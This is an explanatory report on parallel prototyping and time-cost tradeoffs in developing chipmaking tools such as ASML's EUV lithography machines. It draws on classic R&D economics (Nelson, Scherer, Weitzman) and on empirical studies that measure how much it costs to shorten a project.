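# Parallel prototyping in chipmaking tool development: how far money can replace time

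## What does it mean to buy time with parallel prototypes?

Parallel prototyping is the practice of building and testing several designs or approaches at the same time instead of one after another. The team expects to throw away most of the hardware, and accepts the waste because it learns sooner which design works. In an early example from 1934, DuPont synthesised 81 polyamide compounds in the search that led to nylon and carried five of them into further experiments, as the economist F. M. Scherer (2011) recounts in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

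It is less clear whether the same method suits chipmaking tools, because each one is large, expensive and slow to build. The lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, is among the hardest to develop. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives a development time of more than two decades for the current leading type. ASML, the Dutch company that makes these machines, spent over €6 billion of its own money on the research across 17 years. The question is how much of that time more money could have saved, and what it would have had to be spent on.

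### How a lithography machine works

Manufacturers build chips on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, adding transistors and wiring layer by layer. Lithography sets where the lines and holes of each layer go. The manufacturer coats the wafer with photoresist (or resist), a chemical that changes when light strikes it. A lithography machine then projects light from a mask, a plate that, according to ASML, carries the layer's pattern at four times its final size, and the optics shrink the image and focus it on the resist. After each exposure, the machine shifts the wafer and prints another copy beside the last. Other tools etch or deposit material to follow the printed pattern, and the wafer returns to lithography for its next layer. In a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said a wafer of the advanced "3-nanometre" generation goes through about 70 of these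 lithography rounds.

About 20 of the 70 use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print finer features than the deep ultraviolet light of older machines. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine needs a vacuum inside and has to steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses, as VerWey (2024) explains in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*.

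The light source drops about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 30 micrometres wide, into the path of a powerful laser. In the version that van Gerven (2017) described in the trade magazine Bits&Chips, a weak first pulse flattens each droplet and a much stronger second pulse vaporises it into a plasma that emits EUV light. Patel describes three pulses in current machines. Source power is the amount of usable light, in watts, that reaches the rest of the machine, and it largely determines how many wafers the machine can expose in an hour.

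Much of that light never reaches the wafer. Each mirror in the optics has over 100 thin layers, and the makers polish it to a smoothness of less than one atom's thickness, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. But each one reflects only around 70 percent of the light, and *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z* lists six to eight of them between mask and wafer. Six reflections leave about 12 percent of the light and eight leave about 6 percent, not counting losses on the way to the mask or at the mask itself, which is also a mirror in an EUV machine.

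The wafer stage is the table that carries the wafer. During an exposure, it moves in the opposite direction to the stage that holds the mask. Munnig Schmidt, in *Ultra-precision engineering in lithographic exposure equipment for the semiconductor industry*, describes accuracies below a nanometre at speeds of several metres a second. The stages need that accuracy because every layer has to line up with the one beneath it, and Patel puts the allowable error between layers at about 3 nanometres.

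These parts depend on each other. A dimmer source requires a more sensitive resist or a slower stage, and an extra mirror requires a brighter source.

How fast anyone can develop such machines now matters for AI too. Leading AI chips are made with EUV machines, which only ASML supplies. Patel estimates that the chips for one gigawatt of data-centre capacity take about 2 million wafer passes through an EUV machine. At 75 wafers an hour and 90 percent running time, one machine makes roughly 590,000 passes a year, so a gigawatt takes a year's work from about three and a half machines. Patel expects EUV supply to become the tightest limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. Jacob (2026), in *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*, reports that ASML says it cannot fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028. Other parts of the supply chain may run short first. Epoch AI's *What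 you need to know about AI chips* (2026) names high-bandwidth memory as perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Extra prototypes do little for a shortage of existing machines, which is mainly a problem of factory space and suppliers, but they affect how soon a faster successor or a competing machine arrives.

### Why one test waits for another

Engineers develop such a machine in cycles. They design a version, build it, test it, and redesign it based on the results. Size alone makes each cycle slow. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts from some 5,000 suppliers and weighs around 180 tonnes, by VerWey's count. Patel adds that ASML assembles it in the factory, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, then rebuilds and tests it there, which takes many months. Versions therefore come years apart. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, a pre-production machine in 2010 and a production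 machine in 2013, and the first consumer devices with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019.

Size makes each cycle long, but the next cycle has to wait because its design depends on what engineers learn from testing the previous one. In the light source, for example, some of the tin settles on the nearby mirror and dims it. Engineers now feed hydrogen into the chamber, where it reacts with the tin to form a gas that pumps can remove. A team that has never run a source at high power can only guess how quickly tin builds up, and therefore how much hydrogen it needs. If it builds two sources at the same time, both will be based on the same guess.

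Scherer (1966) worked out the general point decades earlier in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*. He modelled a project as a list of possible approaches, each with some chance of success, which a manager may run all at once or spread over several periods. He then assumed that each completed trial improves the odds of later ones or lowers their cost. Running every approach in the first period finishes the project as early as possible, but no trial can benefit from the results of another. Scherer allowed that teams working side by side may trade ideas, which favours running approaches in parallel. He thought learning over time was probably the stronger effect, but admitted that there was little evidence.

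In this report, serial iteration means a sequence in which each design depends on the last test. It is the hardest part of development to shorten by spending more money.

### Three ways to spend money on speed

Scherer's 2011 paper revisits his and Merton Peck's 1962 study of weapons programmes and lists three ways to finish a development project sooner at a higher cost.

A manager can assign more people to the same tasks, but each addition saves less time than the last. A second crew may nearly halve the time it takes to polish a set of mirrors, while a tenth crew mostly waits for equipment.

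**Overlapping stages.** A team can start a later step before it has all the information from the earlier one. For example, the designers of the wafer stage might choose its speed while the source team is still measuring how much light the source can deliver. If it delivers less than they assumed, they have built the wrong stage and must redo part of the work. Companies still use the method widely, and Roemer, Ahmadi and Wang (2000) note that overlapping design and development is commonly considered the most promising way to shorten product development.

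A sponsor can fund two or more routes to the same goal so that, in Peck and Scherer's words, "at least one approach will hit the mark at the earliest possible moment." Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, describe the same policy as continuing two or more approaches until the choice between them is clear. They say it provides better information for that choice, keeps options open, and insures against a bad outcome.

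Speeding up a slow project can save money, because a programme that drags on keeps paying its standing staff and facilities every month. Scherer recalls that General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer answered that this is true only until a project has eliminated such avoidable delay. It makes sense to talk of buying time only after that point, when each further month saved costs extra.

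The rest of this report is mainly about the third method, the one that directly addresses uncertainty about which design will work. For a new type of machine, that uncertainty is a large part of the problem. A branch is one of the approaches a sponsor pursues in parallel. The number of branches worth paying for depends on their cost, their odds of success and the value of finishing early.

### Rivals, variants and duplicates

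"Several prototypes at once" can describe three quite different purchases.

Developing rival approaches is good insurance because they rest on different physics, so the failure of one doesn't imply the failure of another. In the early 2000s, for example, the Japanese toolmaker Nikon was developing both EUV lithography and a technique that projects the pattern with electrons instead of light. Insurance was needed because it was hard to tell which approach would succeed. In 1997 a task force convened by SEMATECH, the American chip industry's research consortium, ranked EUV fourth among possible successors to optical lithography, behind X-rays, electrons and ions.

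Variants share a basic approach but differ in some part of it. EUCLIDES, the European EUV programme that ASML led from 1998, evaluated both plasma light sources and synchrotrons, which are ring-shaped particle accelerators that emit light from circling electrons. Either source would have supplied light to a machine with the same vacuum and mirrors. Someone designing the whole machine would have called these variants, while a light-source engineer would have called them rivals. Testing variants can determine which version of a component is best, but it doesn't protect a project if the shared approach fails.

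Duplicate prototypes are copies of one design. In 2006, ASML shipped prototypes to two research centres, IMEC in Belgium and the College of Nanotechnology, Science, and Engineering in New York State. Two machines give twice the running hours and let two groups of researchers work on masks, resists and processes. The New York group used its machine to make the first EUV test chips in 2008. But both copies have the same design errors, and correcting them requires a new design.

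Counting prototypes without asking how they differ therefore overstates the insurance they provide. Five light sources from one design office may give protection closer to that of two independent ones. In 1966 Scherer warned that parallel teams inside one organisation tend to keep to the narrow approach its professional leaders favour, citing the Air Force's early attachment to a single method of protecting missile warheads during re-entry. His 2011 paper adds that trials clustered around the same broad technique return less than the same number of independent trials.

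### An invented schedule

Suppose every component takes six months to build and two months to test. These figures are made up, and real tests are less tidy.

In the first project, a team has three designs for a tin-droplet nozzle. Exactly one works, and nobody can tell which. If the team tries them one at a time, it finishes after 8, 16 or 24 months, or 16 on average, and builds two nozzles on average. If it builds all three together, it finishes in 8 months but pays for three nozzles. On average, the team saves eight months by paying for one extra nozzle. It can build them together because no design depends on the result of another nozzle's test.

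In the second project, the team needs a light source, then a way to protect the mirrors from the tin that source throws off, then a resist suited to the light those mirrors deliver. We assume that each component works the first time, as long as its designers know the previous result.

| Schedule for the second project | Months to finish | Components built |
|---|---|---|
| One step after another | 24 | 3 |
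| Three rival sources at the start, then one step after another | 24 | 5 |
| Every component built in advance for three possible results of each test | 12 | 13 |

The extra sources in the second row save no time, because the branches are all within the first step and the delay is between steps. They would have been worth having only if the first source might have failed.

In the last row, the team builds every component before it knows the test results that the designs depend on. It assumes that the source test can come out in one of three ways and builds a mirror protection for each. It also builds a resist for each of the nine combinations of source result and mirror result. All thirteen components, including the source, are ready after six months, and the team then runs three tests in a row, picking the matching part each time. This halves the schedule, but the team builds more than four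 times as much hardware and never uses ten of the components. With ten possible results per test, the same plan needs 111 components, and it fails if a test produces a result the team did not prepare for.

Even with unlimited hardware, this project takes 12 months because the team cannot start the mirror test until it knows how the source behaved. That is its time floor, the shortest it can take at any budget. Duplicate machines might lower the floor a little where engineers can divide a test among them, for instance by exposing different batches of wafers on each. But testing whether a mirror still reflects properly after two months beside the plasma takes two months, however many machines the team has.

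## How many prototypes are worth building at once?

The nozzle team's choice was easy because it knew that exactly one of its three designs worked. Sponsors usually know only rough odds and must decide how many designs to pay for before any test result comes in. The economist Richard Nelson, who worked on US Air Force research policy at the RAND Corporation, gave a numerical example of this decision in a 1961 article. Scherer retells it in his 2011 paper.

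### Nelson's fighter aircraft

An air force wants a new fighter and has several designs on paper. Building and flying a prototype of any one of them costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 0.4 probability of being good, and the flights show whether it is good or poor. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months, while finishing a poor one costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. If several prototyped designs are good, the air force picks one of them at random to finish. If none is, it finishes one of the poor ones.

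With a single prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million. The expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50, or 58 months. With two prototypes, the air force has to finish a poor design only if both prototypes are poor, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months. The second prototype adds $10 million but cuts the expected cost of later development by $12 million.

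The same reasoning works for any number of branches, N. The chance that every design is poor is 0.6^N. In millions of dollars and in months:

- expected cost = 50 + 10N + 50 × 0.6^N
- expected time = 40 + 30 × 0.6^N

After the second branch, saving time costs money. To decide how many branches to run, Nelson assumed that each month of delay costs the air force $1 million. The two lines then add up to 90 + 10N + 80 × 0.6^N.

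| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Total with delay at $1 million a month ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

The 80 in the formula is the penalty for ending up with a poor design, which combines $50 million in extra development and 30 extra months. Each new branch reduces the chance of that outcome by less than the one before. The third branch cuts the expected penalty by $11.5 million, more than the $10 million it costs. The fourth cuts it by only $6.9 million, so the air force should stop at three.

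The total barely changes between two branches and four, so a sponsor who misjudges the number by one loses little. The large saving comes from pursuing more than one design. RAND's other work found the same range. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports RAND's conclusion that the benefit of each extra trial falls rapidly beyond three or four.

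That conclusion depends on what a month is worth. In the fighter example, three branches are best if a month is worth about $0.65 million to $2.2 million. A fifth branch is worth adding only if a month is worth more than $4.8 million, and a tenth only above $81 million, because the tenth brings the expected finish forward by less than four days. Scherer objected to treating delay as a simple monthly charge, because a finished project usually brings in benefits for years and a late one loses the benefits of the months it missed. The cost of delay should therefore be based on the value of the product, and a sponsor should run more branches when the product is more valuable.

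When each design is unlikely to be good, building many prototypes at once makes sense only if missing a good design would be very expensive. If a miss costs $2 billion instead of $80 million, and a prototype still costs $10 million, the best number of prototypes is nine when each design has a 0.4 chance of being good and 45 when each has a 0.05 chance. But with only $80 million at stake, a 0.05 chance doesn't justify even a second prototype, which would save less than $4 million on average.

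A prototype also has to be cheap compared with the rest of the project. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends parallel paths most strongly where the technical advance is large, nobody can tell which design is best, and prototypes cost little next to the whole system. In the fighter example, even a second branch would not be worth building if a prototype cost more than $19.2 million. The cost condition is hard to meet for a whole lithography machine, because its prototype contains nearly everything the finished product does. A nozzle or a resist meets it much more easily.

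### The 40 months that money cannot remove

The expected time never falls below 40 months, however many prototypes the air force builds, because building and flying them takes 20 months and finishing a good design takes another 20. Extra prototypes shrink only the term 30 × 0.6^N, which comes from the risk of being left with a poor design. With one prototype, that term is 18 of the 58 months. Parallel prototypes can therefore cut the expected schedule by at most 31 percent, and three of them already cut it by about 20 percent.

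This is the same time floor as in the three-step light-source project. The sponsor can lower it only by building, testing or finishing faster. The floor would be higher if the work had more than two steps in a row. A lithography machine goes through several complete versions before it reaches production, so the part of its schedule that extra branches can shorten may well be smaller than the fighter's.

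### Building one prototype after another

Nelson compared only plans in which all the prototypes start together. Scherer pointed out that the air force could also build one, test it, and start a second only if the first was poor. If it allows up to three attempts and finishes the third design whatever the tests show, the expected cost is $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but the expected time is 65.7 months, longer than any of them.

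When a prototype fails, another attempt takes $10 million and 20 months. It has a 0.4 chance of avoiding the $50 million and 30 months that a poor design adds, which saves $20 million and 12 months on average. Each retry therefore saves a net $10 million on average but adds 8 months, which is worthwhile if a month is worth less than $1.25 million. At Nelson's $1 million a month, the three-attempt plan has a total cost of $146.1 million, slightly less than a single prototype and much more than three in parallel.

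Abernathy and Rosenbloom called this the sequential strategy. As Lenfle quotes them, the manager commits "to the best evident approach" and tries another only if the first fails. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* combined studies of actual projects with a computer simulation to find out what managers need to know to choose between sequential and parallel strategies. Abernathy and Rosenbloom concluded that managers can collect the necessary economic data in real projects, and that ignoring it is costly.

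Mixing parallel and sequential prototyping beats using either alone. If the air force builds two prototypes at once, and three more only if both are poor, it expects to spend $84.7 million over 49.5 months, which is cheaper and faster than building two with no second round. The second round takes 20 months, but three new designs have a 78 percent chance of including a good one, which would save 30 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the expected total is $134.2 million, about $3 million less than the best parallel plan.

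Scherer studied such mixed schedules in 1966, using an example with a much lower chance of success, 0.05 for each approach. The sponsor is willing to try up to 60 approaches, which gives a 95 percent chance that at least one works. If the sponsor runs all 60 in the first period, it pays for all 60. If it spreads them evenly over two periods and stops at the first success, it pays for about 36 on average. Over six periods, it pays for about 24.

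Running more approaches in each successive period is slightly cheaper than spreading them evenly. For six periods, Scherer found that the best plan was to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 approaches. The largest batch goes last because the sponsor pays for it only if every earlier approach has failed. This plan saved only 3.3 percent compared with running ten in every period, and it delays the expected finish from about 2.4 periods to 2.9. It suits a sponsor with a fixed deadline at the end of the sixth period. For a sponsor who wants the earliest average finish, Scherer found in trial calculations that running slightly more approaches early on was better, though again the difference was small.

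In 2011 he reworked the problem for a search in which each trial has a 1 percent chance of success, as in early drug discovery. Planning for two yearly rounds of trials instead of one raised profits substantially, but a third or fourth round added little. The expected finish slipped from 1 year with one round to 1.42 years with two, 1.70 with three and 1.92 with four. A second round is therefore usually worth having. His 1966 calculations also showed that profit depended heavily on the number of approaches started per period and very little on how many periods the plan covered. He advised choosing the best number for this year and working the problem out again next year, using the new results.

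How well this advice applies to lithography depends on how long each round of prototypes takes. A second round might add a few months for nozzle tests but would add years for whole machines.

### What a failed prototype teaches

The calculations so far assume that the air force learns nothing from a failed prototype. Engineers normally do learn something, which strengthens the case for working in series, because prototypes built side by side can't benefit from those lessons. As an invented example, suppose each poor prototype raises the next design's chance of being good, from 0.4 on the first attempt to 0.6 on the second and 0.8 on the third. Three attempts in series now cost an expected $70.8 million and take 58.2 months, about as long as a single prototype. At $1 million a month, the total is $129.0 million, lower than any plan without learning.

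*Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* models the same tradeoff between speed and learning, and the best plan in the model can combine parallel and serial tests.

The number of prototypes worth building at once depends on how much engineers learn from a test and how soon. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, studied American military projects. He compared 35 forecasts of completion dates from eight missile programmes with the actual dates, and the errors shrank fairly continuously in seven of the eight. In jet engines, a preliminary model costing $5 million to $15 million predicted final performance much better than a design study did, although serious problems could still turn up after $150 million of spending. Klein concluded that modest early spending often yields a good deal of information, which is the condition for several early branches to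 be worthwhile.

His own evidence on radar is less encouraging. In all but two of the dozen airborne radar programmes he looked at, the developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it. Scherer, in a comment printed with Klein's paper, added that engineers resolve a project's many unknowns at different rates. Abernathy (1971), in *Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects*, worked out which rate of learning best explained the choices and outcomes in 21 real projects, and found that it was fairly slow. When learning is slow, the sponsor has to fund each branch for longer before it can drop the losers, so each branch costs more.

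A test can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the fighter's test flights identify good and poor designs correctly only 80 percent of the time, and the air force always picks a design that passed if any did. The best number of prototypes falls from three to two, and the gain over building one falls from $10.7 million to $1.5 million. Building three is now worse than building one. A short bench test of a light source could easily be that unreliable, since it would miss the slow dimming of the mirror. For a component like that, a longer test may be a better use of money than another design.

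### When only the best result counts

Nelson's designs are either good or poor, but the quality of many parts of a lithography machine varies by degrees. The sponsor wants the brightest light source it can get, for instance, so a second successful design is worth having if it is brighter than the first.

Suppose the performance of a new design follows a bell curve (a normal distribution). The standard deviation measures its spread, and about two-thirds of designs fall within one standard deviation of the average. If a team builds N independent designs and keeps the best, the expected performance of that design, in standard deviations above the average, is the integral of x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) over all x. φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single design falls below x.

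| Designs built | Expected best result (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The gains from adding designs shrink quickly. Going from 10 designs to 100 raises the expected best by 0.97 standard deviations, which is less than the gain from going from one design to four. A team should add another design as long as the rise in the expected best, multiplied by the value of one standard deviation, is more than the design costs.

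For example, suppose that the power of new light sources has a standard deviation of 10 watts, that the sponsor values each watt at $1 million, and that each test source costs $2 million. The second source adds an expected $5.6 million in value and the third adds $2.8 million. The fourth adds only $1.8 million, less than it costs, so the team should build three. The best of the three is expected to be 8.5 watts above the average, for a total cost of $6 million.

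If the team builds the sources one at a time, it can stop as soon as it has a good enough one. The best cut-off is the level at which the expected gain from one more source equals its cost, which in this example is 4.9 watts above the mean. The team would need to build about 3.2 sources on average to find one that clears the cut-off, and that source would average 11.3 watts above the mean. The series plan costs slightly more and produces a clearly better source, but it takes more than three rounds of building and testing instead of one. If each round costs the sponsor more than about $1.5 million in delay, building three at once is the better plan. Scherer found in 1966 that, in general, parallel work becomes more attractive the more a decision-maker cares about quality above the minimum, though series work can still be worthwhile.

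All of this assumes that the designs are independent, but designs from one office rarely are. If the correlation between them is 0.5, each figure in the table shrinks by about 30 percent, and five correlated designs do slightly worse than three independent ones.

The bell curve is also an assumption, and a more lopsided distribution changes the answer. In 2011 Scherer simulated research spending as throwing darts at a board of 100 cells. Most cells held a small payoff and a few held an enormous one, and hitting the same cell again earned nothing. Across 40 such boards, cells paid $7,032 on average, and the largest payoff on each board averaged $334,532. At $4,000 a dart or less, average profit was highest at 100 darts, the most he tried. At $6,000 a dart it peaked at 50, although a player with perfect aim would have thrown only 22. At higher prices the best number dropped to between 15 and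 40, and luck played a large part.

Scherer's numbers overstate the value of extra trials in chipmaking, because the payoffs on his dartboard add up, whereas a toolmaker ends up using one light source. But when a few results are far better than the rest, it is still worth trying for much longer. Results from small variations on a nozzle probably follow something close to the bell curve, while results from completely different ways of making the plasma may be spread more like the payoffs on the dartboard.

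### Which design to try first

A sponsor who can't afford every branch at once also has to choose the order, and the obvious order can be wrong. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a research department that can develop two technologies for making the same product but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. Omega costs 20 and takes two periods, with a 0.2 chance of saving 240 and a 0.8 chance of saving nothing. Interest is 10 percent per period.

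Alpha has an expected value of 55.5 if developed on its own, and omega only 19.7. Yet the department's expected value is slightly higher if it starts with omega (56.3) than if it starts with alpha (55.9). If omega succeeds, the department stops without paying for alpha, which it can still develop if omega fails. If the department starts with alpha and gets the lower result, it develops omega anyway.

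Weitzman turned this into a general rule. Each option has a reservation price, the payoff that would leave the sponsor indifferent between stopping with that sum in hand and testing the option. With c as the cost, x as the uncertain payoff and β as the discount factor for the time the test takes, the reservation price z solves

c = β × E[max(x − z, 0)] − (1 − β) × z

where E stands for the expected value. The equation gives about 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha. The sponsor should always test the untested option with the highest reservation price, and stop once its best result so far is above the reservation price of everything left. A long shot with a large payoff often comes first, because the sponsor can throw away a bad result but may end the whole search with a good one. When every option would lead to the same payoff, the rule reduces to starting with the highest chance of success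 per dollar.

In Weitzman's model, the sponsor tests one option at a time and the options are unrelated. He said that parallel search seemed very hard to model well, but suspected that something like his rule would still be part of the best policy. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that searching in order of reservation price is still best for many kinds of searcher who learn along the way. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, found that both the best order and the best stopping point can change if the sponsor can commit to an option without testing it, as a company in a hurry might.

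Lenfle has a more basic objection, which also applies to Nelson's model. These theories mostly assume that the sponsor starts with a complete list of approaches and only has to choose among them. Managers of the Manhattan Project combined approaches and added new ones as they went along, and a formula for the best number of branches cannot account for approaches that nobody has thought of yet.

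## What does it cost to save a month in real projects?

Nelson made up the costs in his fighter example, but a few economists have tried to measure the same tradeoff in real company projects. They report it as a time-cost elasticity, the percentage rise in a project's cost when its manager cuts the schedule by one percent. At an elasticity of 1, each month saved costs about as much as an average month of the project. At 2, it costs about as much as two average months. A negative elasticity means the faster project also costs less.

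### Asking the managers

Nobody can run the same project twice at different speeds, so early researchers relied on managers' estimates. In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) asked managers what each of 29 product innovations would have cost if the company had allowed more or less time, then fitted a curve to the answers. For projects near their minimum time, the median elasticity was 1.75, so finishing 10 percent sooner would raise the cost by about 20 percent.

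Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, used a similar approach for 20 projects in which companies set up factories abroad with American technology. Fifteen had an elasticity above one. The elasticity was higher when nobody had yet used the technology commercially, when the project was large and when a larger firm ran it, and all three conditions apply to developing a new lithography machine.

*The time-cost tradeoff in research and development* (Graves, 1989) reviewed the field and found that estimates generally lay between 1 and 2. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the samples were small and the best-known studies used the same method. If managers tend to exaggerate the cost of haste, the estimates in all of those studies would be too high.

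### The shape of the cost curve

The curve in these studies is

C = V × exp(φ / (t/α − 1))

where C is the cost of the project and t is its duration. α is the project's time floor. V is the cost that the project approaches when it has unlimited time. φ (phi) sets how early the cost starts to climb as the schedule shrinks towards the floor. With three unknowns, the researchers need at least three pairs of duration and cost from each project.

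The elasticity follows in three steps. Write x for t/α, the schedule as a multiple of the floor, and take logarithms:

- ln C = ln V + φ / (x − 1)
- the slope of ln C with respect to x is −φ / (x − 1)²
- the elasticity is −x times that slope, or φx / (x − 1)²

V drops out, so the elasticity depends only on φ and on how close the project already is to its floor. The table shows an invented project with a floor of 60 months, a V of $500 million and a φ of 0.2.

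| Schedule (months) | Multiple of the floor | Total cost ($ million) | Elasticity | Cost of saving one more month ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.0 | 611 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 90 | 1.5 | 746 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 84 | 1.4 | 824 | 1.75 | 18 |
| 78 | 1.3 | 974 | 2.9 | 39 |
| 72 | 1.2 | 1,359 | 6 | 129 |
| 66 | 1.1 | 3,695 | 22 | 1,817 |

Cutting the schedule from 1.5 times the floor to 1.2 times saves 18 months and multiplies the cost by about 1.8. Cutting it to 1.1 times the floor multiplies the cost by about five, and the last six months alone cost $2.3 billion. Scherer calculated the cost of parallel branches in 1966 and found the same pattern, with expected cost rising at an increasing rate as the expected finish moves earlier.

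One project can therefore have an elasticity of 0.4 or 22, depending on its starting schedule. This invented project matches Mansfield's median of 1.75 at 84 months, 40 percent above its minimum schedule. A manager who planned for 72 months and budgeted for further cuts at the median rate would badly underestimate their cost.

The last column also shows when the sponsor of the invented project should stop shortening the schedule, which is when saving another month would cost more than the month is worth. If a month is worth $30 million, the best schedule is 79 months. If it is worth $100 million, the best schedule is 73 months, so a sponsor who values time more than three times as highly gets the product only six months sooner. Mansfield and colleagues made a similar calculation for the projects they studied. Assuming the managers' estimates were right, they worked out how long each project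 should have taken to earn the highest expected profit and compared that with its actual duration.

### What software engineers measured

Software companies have argued about schedules for decades, and some have kept good records. Larry Putnam, who founded the estimating firm QSM, linked the size of a program to the effort and time that go into it. In the form that Putnam gave in a NASA conference paper,

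S = c × K^(1/3) × t^(4/3)

where S is the number of lines of code, K is the total effort, t is the development time and c is a constant for the team's technology. Rearranging the equation for a program of fixed size gives K = (S/c)³ / t⁴. The elasticity is therefore 4, whatever the schedule. Finishing 10 percent sooner takes 52 percent more effort, and finishing in half the time takes 16 times as much.

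Barry Boehm's model, COCOMO, predicts a much smaller increase in effort from shortening a schedule than Putnam's equation does. In his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, cutting a schedule to 75 percent of normal raises the effort by 23 percent, an elasticity of about 0.7. He treated anything shorter as practically impossible, so his model sets a minimum schedule, while in Putnam's equation the effort keeps rising steeply. Boehm also added a few percent to the effort when a project ran well past its normal schedule.

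Boehm and Putnam agreed closely on what a normal schedule is. QSM's *The Impossible Region, Revisited* gives Boehm's normal duration in months as 2.5 times the cube root of the effort in person-months, and Putnam's as 2.15 times. QSM refitted the formula to projects completed in this century and got a multiplier of 2.0. With these three multipliers, a program of 1,000 person-months would normally take 25, 21.5 or 20 months.

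They disagreed about how much extra effort it takes to beat that schedule, and later specialists have not settled the question. In conference slides, Gaffney (2008) applied three sets of model parameters to the same 4 percent schedule cut. The estimates of extra effort were 0.3 percent, 3.5 percent and 16 percent, a more than 50-fold range, though he noted that some people would find the highest figure unrealistic.

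Data from finished projects give some support to the idea that rushing software development raises its cost. QSM found that teams whose schedules ran more than two standard deviations over the average delivered a median of around 28 function points (a measure of what the software does) per staff month, compared with around 6 for teams that finished slightly faster than average. QSM sells estimating tools built on Putnam's model, so it has an interest in the result, but its data do come from real projects.

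These figures are all hard to apply to hardware. The cost of software is almost entirely people's time, and a rushed team loses much of that time to coordination. A toolmaker also pays for parts that take months to make and for machines to test them on, and extra engineers help little with either.

### Projects that were both faster and cheaper

Strategy researchers call the extra cost of haste "time compression diseconomies", and long treated it as a normal feature of business. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time Compression (Dis)economies*, looked for it in 459 oil and gas investment projects worldwide between 1997 and 2010, a sample about nine times as large as Mansfield's and Teece's combined. About 88 percent of the projects had a negative elasticity, meaning they could have been both faster and cheaper. On average, finishing a month sooner would have cut a project's cost by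 $6.3 million. The other 12 percent showed the tradeoff between time and cost that the earlier studies had found almost everywhere.

The evidence from military hardware is similar. *Time Is Money* (Wood, 2013) describes a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology dissertation in which McNutt compared 154 American defence projects. Cost rose with the fourth power of development time, so a project that took twice as long cost about 16 times as much. In Putnam's equation, by contrast, cost is inversely proportional to the fourth power of development time.

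Both can be right, because McNutt compared different projects and Putnam's equation describes one program at different speeds. A destroyer takes longer to develop than a radio and costs more, but rushing the destroyer wouldn't necessarily save the navy money. The cube-root formulas show the same pattern in software, where a program that takes eight times the effort normally takes twice as long.

Lichtenberg (1988), in *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment*, ran into the same problem with a large set of research projects that American defence contractors had reported to the Pentagon. Projects that lasted 1 percent longer used 1.27 percent more effort in basic research and less than 1 percent more in development. Reading this as a tradeoff would give a negative elasticity, as if shortening a project reduced the effort it needed. The projects were also tiny, typically occupying about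 one professional for 1.4 years. Lichtenberg counted only the professionals' time, which made up just under half of research spending.

### Why the answers differ

Project size can't explain everything in the oil and gas results, since analysts can adjust for it. It is much harder to adjust for how well a project was managed. Bad management makes a project both late and expensive, through rework, idle crews and orders for the wrong parts.

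Suppose two firms are building the same plant. The well-run firm can finish in 60 months for $100 million or in 50 months for $120 million. The badly run firm can finish in 80 months for $160 million or in 70 months for $183 million. Both face an elasticity of about 1, so either would have to pay more to go faster. If both choose their slower option, an outsider who sees only the results will conclude that saving 20 months also saves $60 million. But the badly run firm could get those savings only by becoming better run, which a larger budget doesn't buy.

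Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida attribute the negative elasticities to inefficiency. They say the finding suggests that time compression diseconomies are rarer than the literature assumed, but does not disprove them. Firms handled speed more efficiently when they were larger, had more experienced managers or spent more on research, and when their projects were in richer and more stable countries.

Other causes can push time and cost up together. The oil industry builds in booms, when companies compete for the same engineers and shipyards. *Pro-Cyclical Petroleum Investments and Cost Overruns in Norway*, a study of Norwegian projects, links such tight supplier markets to higher prices and to trouble managing projects. Oil prices rose for much of the period from 1997 to 2010, so some of the 459 projects may have been slow and expensive because they started during a boom.

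Wood cites a 2008 review by the US Government Accountability Office, in which 63 percent of the weapons programmes that supplied data had changed their requirements after development began. Costs grew by 72 percent in those programmes, against 11 percent in the others. A long programme gives the buyer more time to make such changes and Congress more budgets in which to cut funding, so shortening a defence programme might well save money in itself.

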